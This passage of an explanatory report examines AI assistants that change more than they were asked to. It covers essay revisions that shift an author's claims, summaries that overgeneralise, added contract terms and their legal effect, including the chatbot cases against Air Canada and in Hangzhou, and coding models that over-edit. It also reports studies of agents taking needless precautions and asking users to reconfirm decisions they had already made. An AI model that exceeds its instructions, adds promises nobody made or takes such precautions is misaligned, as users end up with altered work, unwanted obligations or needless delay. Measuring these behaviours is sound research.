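The added condition may also lead a reader to think that a sceptical student would accept the cars once they were efficient, because "not until" usually suggests that the wait will end when the condition is met. The strict test does not detect this effect. The revision of the preceding sentence also adds a claim, that the tension would last until production costs fall.

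None of these changes correct grammar. A request should be read together with its supporting material, but Abdulhai and colleagues don't say whether the model had seen the expert's comments. If an expert had asked the student to explain what would make the country ready, adding a condition might have been within scope. But it is hard to imagine a comment that would justify reversing the student's reason.

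A published example also can't show how common such changes are. For that, Abdulhai and colleagues rely largely on a numerical measure of meaning.

### Does embedding distance measure meaning?

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training places texts used in similar ways close together, so "The doctor was late" should be nearer to "The physician arrived after the appointed time" than to a recipe for soup. The distance between a draft and its revision serves as a measure of how far the meaning has shifted. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced the positions to the two dimensions in which the essays varied most and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision.

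One objection is that an essay's position depends on its style as well as its meaning. Replacing "may" with "will" changes the claim, but it may barely move a long essay because only one short word is different. A formal paraphrase in new vocabulary could move the essay much further without adding any claims.

Several of the study's results support the objection. In the general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. If every essay becomes more formal and less personal, the arrows could all point the same way even if no student's argument changed. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second embedding model, which guards against quirks of the first but not against a weakness that both share.

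The "minimal" revisions are also less restrained than their name suggests. The models were told to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count", which invites a complete rewording. With the expert's comments and the smaller of the two embedding models, Gemini 2.5 Flash's shift was 0.312 for minimal revisions and 0.354 for expansions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's shift was larger for minimal revisions, at 0.225, than for expansions, at 0.199. A measure that tracked new claims closely should show a clearer gap between rewording an essay and elaborating on its ideas.

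The grammar results come closest to an ordinary request for correction, so they need the most careful reading. When the models had only the essay and the instruction to revise it for grammar, the average shifts on the second embedding model were small, between 0.010 and 0.013. When they also had the expert's comments, the shift roughly tripled, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. But the experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as on wording. Acting on those comments meant following one part of the instructions at the expense of another, which is different from making changes nobody had suggested.

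The averages therefore don't show how often a plain request to fix the grammar changes an essay's meaning, since a reversed comparison or a lost "perhaps" might barely affect them. Finding out would require checking the edits sentence by sentence with something like the allowed-situation test.

The study gives a better reason to distrust open-ended requests. In one draft, a student listed the arguments on both sides, said that both had valid points and came down in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini's general revision dropped the concession and most of the specific objections. It also called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", which the student hadn't recommended in that passage. A request for general improvement lets the assistant tighten the argument, but doesn't ask it to decide what the author recommends.

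### When people choose how to use the model

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a separate experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. About half of those with access used it lightly or not at all to generate text, and the rest relied on it heavily. The experiment's best-known result doesn't concern editing.

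The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who had no model. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as the others.

These people had asked the model to write for them, so a neutral essay isn't necessarily an addition. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those without a firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, in which case some of the difference existed before the model wrote anything. The result is still a reason to check whether a drafted essay takes the position its author holds.

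### Edits wider than the instruction

Many users limit a request by pointing to one phrase or sentence. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stay within that kind of limit. The test started from keystroke records of people revising 90 abstracts, of which 45 were the published abstracts of computer science papers and 45 were AI-generated versions for the same papers.

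The team divided the records into bursts of editing, each covering a word, a phrase, or a sentence or more. They sampled 200 bursts and asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve the same piece of text that the person had worked on. One prompt gave general advice about abstracts, a second added a detailed list of the qualities of good writing, and a third told the model outright to stay within the size of the person's edit. The edits came out as follows:

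| Size of the edit | People | General advice | List of qualities | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Phrase | 53% | 14% | 11% | 46% |
| Sentence or more | 37% | 86% | 89% | 53% |

The last column is the strongest evidence of overstepping because the models had an explicit limit there. Only 37% of the tasks allowed an edit of a sentence or more, but 53% of the edits were that large, so at least 16% of the edits exceeded the limit. The models did worst on single-word tasks, which made up 10% of the sample, while only 1% of the edits stayed at one word.

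Stating the limit helped a great deal, as it did for the coding agents in the previous section. But on weak abstracts, the models' edits improved the writing scores less when they were given the limit than when they were given only the list of qualities. A developer who judges an editing model by the quality of the finished text would therefore favour a model that oversteps the limit.

Da Silva and colleagues measured how much text the edits changed, not whether they changed its meaning. Their measure would count a change from "may" to "will" as a minimal edit, although it makes the claim stronger. A model can also reword a whole sentence without altering its claim, but wider edits give it more chances to alter one.

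Kaliutau's experiment gives some idea of how often wide rewriting alters claims. It mainly tested whether model judges notice a planted change, but it first had a model, Gemma 4 31B, reword the text around that change. The prompt told the model to keep every factual statement and qualification, yet a review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them. The sample is small, and the shifts were only judged possible.

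### Summaries that claim more than their source

A summary has to leave things out, and the details that limit a finding are tempting to cut. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 men over sixty. Shortening this to "The drug lowers blood pressure" invents nothing, but it drops a condition and so rules out the possibility, which the paper leaves open, that the drug does nothing for women or younger men.

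*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. The models included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of them made broader claims than the original texts even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

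The psychologist Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that part of the study compared summaries with abstracts, which are unusually compressed and cautious. Any broader wording therefore counted as an error, even if the full paper might have justified it. His objection is reasonable if the question is whether the summary is true. But when someone gives an assistant an abstract to summarize, the abstract is the right standard, because the assistant has no other evidence for a broader claim.

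Grawitch's second objection is harder to answer. The human summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarise research for clinicians. A model could differ from summaries written for that audience without misrepresenting the research. The comparison shows that the models generalised more than these experts did, but not that each broad statement was a mistake.

Belem and colleagues tested whether several newer models preserve the certainty of claims when they summarize sources. They used 500 abstracts from five disciplines and a task modelled on a literature review. Of the claims that could be matched to the source, GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty of 15.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8% and a small Gemini 3.1 model changed 24.8%. These rates are lower than for single sentences, but the changes were more often increases in certainty. Across all five models, increases were 3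 to 11 times as common as decreases.

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. With single scientific sentences, it raised and lowered certainty about equally often. With whole abstracts, it raised certainty 3.6 times as often as it lowered it. The pressure to be brief may explain some of the difference, since hedges are easy to cut. But the studies also used different scoring methods, and people had checked only the method used for single sentences.

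## Additions that create promises or legal duties

When an assistant strengthens a claim in an essay, it misrepresents the author's view, but when it does so in a business email or a contract, the author may also owe someone money. Snell's *Artificial Incompetence*, a study of AI in contract drafting, points out that small details of wording can change the legal meaning of an agreement. Contract law also varies between countries and between US states, so the same added words may bind a sender in one place and not in another.

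### How a few words change a duty

In US and English contracts, "may" normally gives a party a choice and "shall" gives it a duty. Suppose a supplier's draft reads "The supplier may replace faulty parts" and an assistant changes "may" to "shall" because it sounds more formal. The supplier could have refused to replace a part under the original wording, but now a refusal is a breach of contract and the customer can claim damages.

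A phrase about effort can weaken a promise. "We will deliver by Friday" promises a result, while "We will use reasonable efforts to deliver by Friday" promises only to work towards it. How much work that requires depends on the jurisdiction. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court read two efforts clauses as requiring all reasonable steps. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the English High Court thought that "reasonable endeavours", the usual English phrase, probably requires only one reasonable course of action, while "best endeavours" probably requires all of them. An assistant that swaps one phrase for the other to avoid repetition could change how much work a company must do.

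A seller can give a warranty without using the word or meaning to give one. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law whose rules on selling goods apply in every US state except Louisiana. Under its section 2-313, a statement of fact about the goods becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. If an assistant expands "a stainless steel pump" to "a stainless steel pump that withstands sea water", the seller may have to pay when the pump rusts. General praise, such as "an excellent pump", usually doesn't create a warranty.

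If a business in England agrees to provide a service without setting a date, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires it to carry out the service within a reasonable time. An assistant that adds "by Friday" replaces that flexible limit with a fixed one. If it also adds the stock phrase "time is of the essence", the client can end the contract over any delay. In *Union Eagle v Golden Achievement* (1997), an appeal from Hong Kong, the buyer of a flat paid ten minutes late under a contract with such a term, and the Privy Council let the seller cancel the sale and keep the deposit.

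### Does the email bind its sender?

In the email from the first section, "We expect to deliver the report by Friday" became "We will deliver the report by Friday, and revisions are included at no extra cost." Suppose the sender, who works in New York, sent it to a client there without noticing the change. Whether the new promises legally bind the sender depends partly on whether the two already had a contract.

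If they were still negotiating, the email may be an offer. New York courts ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the words and the circumstances. The original sentence was only a forecast. But if the client had asked for a price and a date, and the new sentence arrived with a fee, the client could reasonably think that saying yes would complete the agreement. Replying "Sounds good, go ahead" would then accept the offer, and the fee would be what the client gives in return. The contract would include the Friday deadline and the free revisions.

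Snell argues that the "meeting of the minds" a contract supposedly requires doesn't readily apply when AI does all the contracting, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds because courts in New York and England judge agreement by what the parties say and do. If an assistant adds free revisions to an offer, the client has no way to know that the sender didn't intend them.

The sender could plead mistake. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary that many US courts follow, people can sometimes escape a contract because of their own serious mistake, for example if the other side had reason to know of it. English courts take a similar view. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller priced hare skins by the pound after negotiating entirely by the piece, and the court refused to let the buyer profit from the obvious mistake. But an offer of free revisions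 doesn't look like a mistake, because many firms include them, so the sender would be less protected than if the assistant had dropped a zero from the price.

If the parties had signed their contract a month earlier, the email proposes a change to that contract instead. In England, the promise of free revisions would usually not bind the sender, because the client gives nothing new in return. The sender's risk is greater in New York, where section 5-1103 of the General Obligations Law makes a written and signed change to a contract enforceable even if the other side gives nothing in return. In *Stevens v. Publicis* (2008), a New York appeals court held that emails ending in typed names had amended an employment contract.

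The sender can't use never having read the assistant's version as a defense. Courts in both countries generally hold people to what they sign, even if they haven't read it. They make an exception when the other party tricked the signer into not reading, but the client didn't do that here.

The firm might also argue that the sender had no authority to make the promise. Suppose the sender is an account manager, and only the firm's directors may waive fees. The manager then has neither express nor implied authority to offer free revisions, but may still have *apparent authority*. In the US, under section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a firm is bound if the client reasonably believes that the manager has authority and the belief comes from something the firm did. Putting the manager in charge of the client's account would probably be enough to bind the firm to an offer of a free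 round of revisions, but it would not be enough for an offer of a share in the company.

The assistant has no authority, because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. That doesn't protect a user who lets an agent send messages the user hasn't read. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

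Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that apparent authority should also cover customer-service chatbots, since a business that presents a chatbot as its official channel leads customers to trust it. Her example is a small British shop whose chatbot issued a code for 80% off. The customer placed a large order, and the shop cancelled it and refunded the deposit. The story comes from a Reddit post, and no court ruled on it. The customer had also reportedly spent an hour pushing the discount up, so it is hard to believe they thought the shop had agreed. Her argument is stronger for someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer.

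### Changes that one party hid

The law is much harder on people who slip changes into a document on purpose. One example is *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), which the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided under Michigan law. John Hand, a lawyer, lost his job at Dayton-Hudson in 1982. The company offered him $38,000 to give up all claims against it and gave him a release to consider. Hand retyped it on the same model of typewriter, kept the same headings, paragraphs and punctuation, and attached the list of benefits in the same way, but he added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. A company official signed it, and Hand later sued on those claims.

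Hand admitted that he had prepared the new version deliberately and wanted to "turn the tables" on the company. The judges found fraud without a trial. They excused the official from the duty to read, because Hand had designed the document so that nobody would expect a change. They also upheld the lower court's *reformation* of the release, which rewrote it to match the company's original, so Hand lost his claims. One of the three judges doubted that Michigan law allowed a court to hold Hand to terms he had never accepted, but agreed with the result.

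*Whalen v. Rutherford*, a federal case in Virginia, is closer to what happens with an assistant because it began with a request for one small edit. According to Virginia Business Litigation Lawyer's *When Negotiating Contract, Trying to Slip in Changes Undetected*, Jacqueline Whalen and James Rutherford had a $1.4 million mortgage on a horse farm. A draft agreement made Rutherford responsible for the mortgage, insurance and taxes. Whalen approved it on condition that he delete one paragraph about insurance. Rutherford's revision also required Whalen to make the payments and Rutherford to reimburse her. His agent told her that "the changes were made", and she signed after seeing only the last page, five minutes before the lawyer's office closed.

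Rutherford argued that Whalen should have read the agreement. The court rejected that argument because the duty to read doesn't protect someone who induces the other party not to read. It held only that a reasonable jury could find that Rutherford had committed fraud, so Whalen's claim could go to trial.

### When nobody knew about the change

Fraud depends on a person's state of mind. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, fraud in Michigan requires that the person made a false statement, knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and meant the other side to act on it. Silence can count as a false statement only if the person had a duty to speak. In Virginia, fraud by concealment requires a knowing and deliberate decision not to disclose.

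Now suppose that Rutherford had asked an assistant to delete the insurance paragraph, and the assistant had also switched the payments. If he forwarded the new draft without noticing, he concealed nothing, and the software has no intent that either state's law recognises. Whalen would probably lose a claim for fraud, but she would have other options:

- **Mutual mistake.** Both of them believed that Rutherford was still making the payments. Michigan courts can reform a document when both parties are mistaken about what it contains, with no need for anyone to have acted dishonestly.
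- **Honest misrepresentation.** "The changes were made" suggests that there were no others. Under section 164 of the Restatement of Contracts, a person can cancel a contract if a false statement about something important led them to sign, even if the speaker believed it.
- **Recklessness.** Someone who writes "nothing else has changed" without comparing the versions is stating something they don't know. Whether a court would call that reckless is an open question. It would be harder to defend for a person who knew that assistants often make unrequested edits.

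Rutherford's position would change if he spotted the switch before Whalen signed. Section 161 of the same Restatement treats silence as a false statement when a person knows that speaking up would correct the other side's mistake about a document. He would then be much closer to Hand. A flag from the assistant could have the same effect, since he would find it hard to deny knowing about a change it had pointed out.

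Courts could also look at the intentions of the people who built the software. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after automated programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what one side's programmer had known to decide whether that side had knowingly exploited a mistake. But those programs followed fixed rules, whereas the developer of a language model can't foresee which clause it will add to a particular contract.

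All of these rules protect the party who received the altered document, but the promise the assistant added to the delivery email disadvantages the sender.

### Extra terms in a sale of goods

Businesses often reply to an order with a form that contains their own terms. Under the traditional rule, which England still applies, a reply with new terms is a counter-offer, so there is no contract until the other side accepts it. Section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code replaces that rule for sales of goods in the US.

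Suppose one company orders 500 chairs from another, and the seller asks an assistant to write a short confirmation. The assistant adds that overdue invoices carry interest at the usual trade rate and that the seller gives no warranties. Under section 2-207, the confirmation still accepts the order, unless the seller made acceptance conditional on the new terms. The two additions count as proposals. Between merchants, such proposals become part of the contract automatically unless:

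- the order limited acceptance to its own terms;
- the buyer objects within a reasonable time; or
- the new terms "materially alter" the deal.

Under the official comments, a term materially alters the deal if it would cause surprise or hardship to a party who wasn't expressly aware of it. Removing standard warranties is an example of such a term, while charging ordinary interest on late payments normally isn't. If the buyer never replies, it owes the interest but keeps its warranties. The interest clause creates an obligation, so the code's threshold is higher than the one for a material addition.

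Section 2-207 protects the buyer from unexpected terms in the seller's form, but not the seller from terms its own assistant adds. If the assistant had added free delivery, the buyer could accept that proposal, and the seller would have to provide it. The section also wouldn't apply to the email about the report, because writing a report is a service.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

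No reported case seems to involve a promise that an AI assistant added to a person's email. The closest rulings are about companies whose chatbots gave false answers to the public.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which excluded claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It saw no reason a customer should check one part of a website against another.

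The German case concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two directors call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When the company's chatbot was asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes and offered an appointment. They weren't, and the website had never claimed that they were. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct, according to the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The judges accepted that nobody at the company had chosen the individual answers, but the company had set the chatbot's limits and, after a complaint, had easily stopped the false answers with an extra instruction and a keyword filter. The court allowed an appeal, and the law firm MME (2026) described the judgment of May 12, 2026 as not yet final.

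In China, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about a university and got false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the app insisted that it was right and added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (Li, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, 2026). It also suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The full judgment was not public in February 2026, when lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons described the case in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

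The court gave four reasons why the promise didn't bind the company, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) in the legal newspaper 浙江法治报. First, an AI system is not a legal person and can't act as anyone's agent or messenger. Second, the company hadn't used the system to make or pass on a promise of its own. Third, social attitudes and business customs didn't yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. Fourth, the company had never indicated that the system's output would bind it.

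The three cases differ in several ways that matter:

| | Air Canada | Aesthetify | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about | The airline's own refunds | The company's own directors | A university unconnected with the company |
| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Misleading commercial practice | Promise of compensation, and fault-based liability |
| Loss | Paid full fare for two flights | No proof needed | None shown |
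| Result | C$650.88 in damages | Order to stop, and €260 in costs | Claim dismissed |

Only Liang asked a court to enforce a chatbot's promise. Moffatt won because he had bought tickets relying on false information from a chatbot. His damages equalled the discount it had described, so the result was much the same as enforcing a promise. Liang, by contrast, couldn't show that the false information had affected his decisions. The consumer association didn't need a victim, because German law let it seek an order against advertising likely to mislead people.

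The subject of the answers also explains some of the difference. An airline can check what its chatbot tells people about its refunds, while the Hangzhou court doubted that the provider of a general-purpose app could foresee or control its answers on every subject. This reasoning fits the false information about the university well, but it fits the promise less well because the promise concerned the company's own money. One of the court's four reasons for not enforcing that promise was that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on it.

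On that point, the German and Chinese judges disagree about the facts and about how users can be expected to treat AI answers. Aesthetify argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. The Hamm court found no evidence for this and thought that many people place special trust in a computer's answer. In the Chinese case, the company had put prominent warnings in the app, and a judge of the Hangzhou court told 浙江法治报 that the public should never simply believe what such systems produce. The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions. The AI's promise to Liang came during an argument, so it might have raised that question.

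DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability (liability without fault) for chatbots on companies' own websites. That goes further than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision. A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

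Even the Hangzhou ruling would do little to help the sender of the delivery email. The court relied partly on the company never having adopted the chatbot's promise, but someone who sends an assistant's text to a client under their own name adopts the promises in it.

### What studies of contract drafting have measured

Researchers have begun to test models on contracts, but mostly to judge the quality of the resulting clauses. *RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring unrequested changes. In its system, one copy of a small language model reviews a contract and lists its risks, a second revises the risky clauses and a third checks the revisions. The list gives each risk's category, its location, the exact words that cause it, an explanation and a suggested fix.

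The researchers removed parts of these instructions to find out what each contributed, and recorded how often the system changed a clause that wasn't risky:

| Instructions given to the reviser | Changes to clauses that weren't risky |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.23% |
| Without the suggested fix | 5.19% |
| Without the location | 12.47% |
| Without the exact words | 18.68% |

Without the quoted words, the system often changed unrelated clauses that contained similar terms. Quoting the passage to be changed may therefore be an easy way to keep an assistant from making other changes. The exact rates are less useful because Xu and colleagues don't say whether they are percentages of clauses or of edits, and because the model has only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

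The study also shows that a revision within the scope of a request can contain a term the user didn't choose. One clause excused a party from liability when events outside its control prevented it from performing. The system added that the party must notify the other side within 48 hours. Someone who asks for a safer contract may well want a notice period, but the system chose the 48-hour limit, and a party that gives notice on the third day could lose its protection. The scoring encouraged such additions because the model judge checked for specific figures, time limits and remedies when deciding whether a risk had been removed. In another example, the system gave a contract under German law a clause confirming that each side had given something in return, which German law doesn't require.

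Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small commercial models write clauses of 22 kinds, using prompts aimed at 34 types of failure. They group the 34 types into eight families, such as incompleteness, ambiguity and badly allocated risk, and none of the families consists of unrequested terms. Several of the problems they describe could still be additions:

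- broad disclaimers of responsibility;
- a right for one side to change the service at any time;
- blanket waivers, such as one in which the user gives up all legal claims permanently;
- an assumption about which country's or state's law applies.

Whether a term counts as an addition depends on the prompt. A company that asks for a clause limiting its liability may not have asked for one that covers its own fraud. Narayanan and Singh found that overreaching terms were the main weakness in consumer contracts, where model judges rated 27.2% of clauses as highly problematic. That figure also includes clauses with something missing, so it isn't a rate of additions. One of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the models tested.

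No published study appears to report how often assistants add unrequested clauses in everyday legal work. Narayanan and Singh asked for new clauses, so they had no original to compare with the output. Xu and colleagues started from existing contracts, but another model had standardised the texts and listed the risks, and no client had asked for a particular change. To calculate a usable rate, researchers would need real drafts, the instructions that came with them and a lawyer's judgement of what each instruction covered.

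## Unrequested code and features

How far an assistant has gone beyond a request is easier to measure in code than in a contract, where two lawyers may disagree about the right revision. Researchers can break a working program in one place and ask a model to repair it. Because they know what they broke, they know a very small repair that works, and they can measure how much more the model changed.

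Suppose a function that averages a pupil's test scores starts its running total at 0, and a researcher changes the 0 to a 1. The averages now come out too high. A model might repair the function like this:

```
  def average(scores):
-     total = 1
+     if not scores:
+         return 0
+     total = 0
      for score in scores:
          total += score
      return total / len(scores)
```

Changing the 1 back to a 0 is enough to fix the code. The model also added an unrequested check that returns 0 when there are no scores.

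### Four hundred functions with planted bugs

In *When Models Edit Too Much* (September 2026), Zhu, Lim and Kan applied this method to 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests. They planted one bug in 232 functions and two in the other 168, and kept a broken function only if it failed the original tests. The bugs were small and mechanical, such as `<` in place of `<=`, a list position that was off by one, or a median where the function needed a mean.

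The functions average about 10 lines of working code, and the longest has 34. Half of the repairs change a single token, the smallest meaningful unit of code, such as a name, a number or an operator. No repair changes more than two lines.

Each model received the broken code and a description of what the function should do, but not the tests. The request was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The word "complete" is a slightly poor choice, because a model could interpret it as permission to add whatever seems to be missing. The models were also told not to change the function's documentation or the inputs it accepts.

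### Excess edit distance and added complexity

To measure the size of an edit, the researchers count how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version of the function into the other. They ignore comments and formatting, and divide the count by the length of the longer version. If *C* is the broken function, *G* the known repair, *M* the model's version and *d* this distance, then

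excess edit distance = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

If a broken function has 50 tokens and the right repair replaces one of them, the size of that repair is 1/50, or 0.02. If a model replaces the same token and adds 30 more, it has made 31 changes and its version has 80 tokens. The size of its edit is 31/80, or 0.39, so the excess is 0.37.

The measure is a share of the function, so the same 30 tokens count for less in longer code. In a 300-token function, the excess would be 0.09. The measure also weights all tokens equally. If the model had repaired the 50-token function and replaced just one other token, the excess would be 0.02, even if that change affected who gets a refund.

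The second measure is added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, from SonarSource, a company that makes tools for checking code. Each `if` or loop adds a point, and an `if` inside a loop adds two because the reader has to keep both in mind. The researchers subtract the known repair's score from that of the model's version. In the example with the pupil's scores, the extra check adds one point.

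Both averages include only repairs that pass the tests, because a model that changed nothing would otherwise score well for restraint. Neither measure accounts for what the model told the user in its reply or pull request description, so both count disclosed additions as well as silent ones.

### How much the models added

In one task, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new code checked the input, converted data types, skipped missing values and resampled a curve, and it passed the same five tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan gave the task to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task didn't require a long answer.

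The differences were also large across all 400 functions. These are some of the results with reasoning turned on, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers:

| Model | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity | Excess when asked to preserve the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.077 |
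| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 | 0.226 |

GPT-5.5 repaired more functions than DeepSeek V3.2 and also changed more code that worked.

The last column comes from a second run in which the researchers ended the request with a *preservation instruction*, "but keep as much of the original code as possible." Across 50 set-ups (most models ran both with and without reasoning), the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in every set-up. For a one-token repair in a function of average length, that is like adding about 17 unnecessary tokens instead of 27. Added complexity fell by 26.6%.

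The instruction also raised the share of repairs that passed by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%. One likely reason is that a model changing less working code has fewer chances to break it. But asking a model to keep as much of the code as possible also implies that the code is nearly right, which is true of every function in the benchmark. The same instruction might do harm if a bug needed a large repair.

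The wording of the instruction also matters. With a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the standard instruction reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and a three-line limit reduced it to 0.024. Code written under the three-line limit passed slightly fewer tests than code written under the other instructions, but no fewer than code written from the plain request.

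More reasoning didn't reliably help. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. With the preservation instruction, it helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2 worse. Using a larger model didn't reliably help either. In one family of Qwen models, larger versions repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 with 32 billion.

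Training may be part of the cause. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when they rewarded a model only for correct repairs, its edits grew larger as its repairs improved. Zhu, Lim and Kan tried training models to make smaller edits.

### Do developers agree with the measure?

A large edit isn't necessarily a bad one, so the researchers checked their measures against human judgement. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which models had written them. Excluding ties, the majority found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Added complexity matched their judgements less well, at 72.7% and 69.2%. The developers knew the researchers but couldn't see the scores.

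In another check, one person examined 100 repairs that passed the tests but had a high excess, to see whether the large edits were necessary. They judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative repairs and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary changes. With only 96 cases, the true figure could be between about 74% and 89%, and a second reader might have judged some repairs differently. A single needless check would be enough for a repair to count, so the result doesn't measure how much of the changed code was unnecessary.

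### Is extra validation good engineering?

A developer might consider GPT-5.4's 60 lines careful work, because real data has gaps and a program that checks its input is often better than one that doesn't. Many of the additions in the benchmark were similar. Zhu, Lim and Kan had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 passing repairs with the highest excess from five models. Of these, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63.2% solved the problem again in a different way, 34.7% changed what the function returned or did, and 23.6% added features such as extra labels on a chart.

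An extra check is material, and may be harmful, if it changes what the program does. When there are no scores, the original averaging function divides by zero and stops with an error, so someone at a school using it will notice that a pupil's marks are missing. With the added check, the function returns 0 and the pupil may get a letter about failing the course, so the school may well have preferred the error.

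If another part of the program already guarantees at least one score, the check never has any effect, so the addition is immaterial.

An added check is sometimes the repair the user asked for. Almost a quarter of the planted bugs (22.7%) altered the handling of an unusual case, such as an empty list. A model can validly fix such a bug by writing the missing check in its own way, but the repair may have a high excess if the model's version is longer than the original.

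Passing tests can't show which of these has happened. If no test tries an empty list, the version that stops and the version that returns 0 both pass. Adding that test would help only if someone had already decided what the function should do with an empty list, which the request didn't specify.

In one of the benchmark's examples, the original function saved measurements of processor use to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function save all the records as a single list. The tests passed, but other programs that read the file line by line could fail.

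The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes behaviour. GPT-5.5 judged that 36.4% of the repairs with the highest excess changed what a function returned or did, as did 17.9% of those with an excess between 0 and 0.1. Five models agreed only moderately on this label, so the percentages are rough. Still, a reviewer who looks only at long diffs would miss many of these changes.

### When the evidence says a precaution isn't needed

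Tasks that make clear whether a precaution is warranted are a better test of the objection. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of tasks for coding agents, based on 50 real software projects. The two tasks in a pair differ in one fact. For example, the project's files in one version might show that only one process at a time can write to a file, so a guard against simultaneous writes would serve no purpose, while in the other version that fact is missing or reversed.

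The agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.7% with Claude Opus 5, and the other six models fell in between. These precautions included extra code, repeated tests, backups and requests to confirm a decision the user had already made. In 92.7% of these runs, the final code passed its tests.

When a failure couldn't happen, the agents still took precautions against it in 30.2% of runs, compared with 39.2% when nothing ruled it out. This looks more like habit than judgement, because agents weighing the risks should have taken far fewer precautions against impossible failures. They responded much better when the user stated how much checking to do, such as the number of repetitions, which cut excessive checking from 78.5% to 26.4%.

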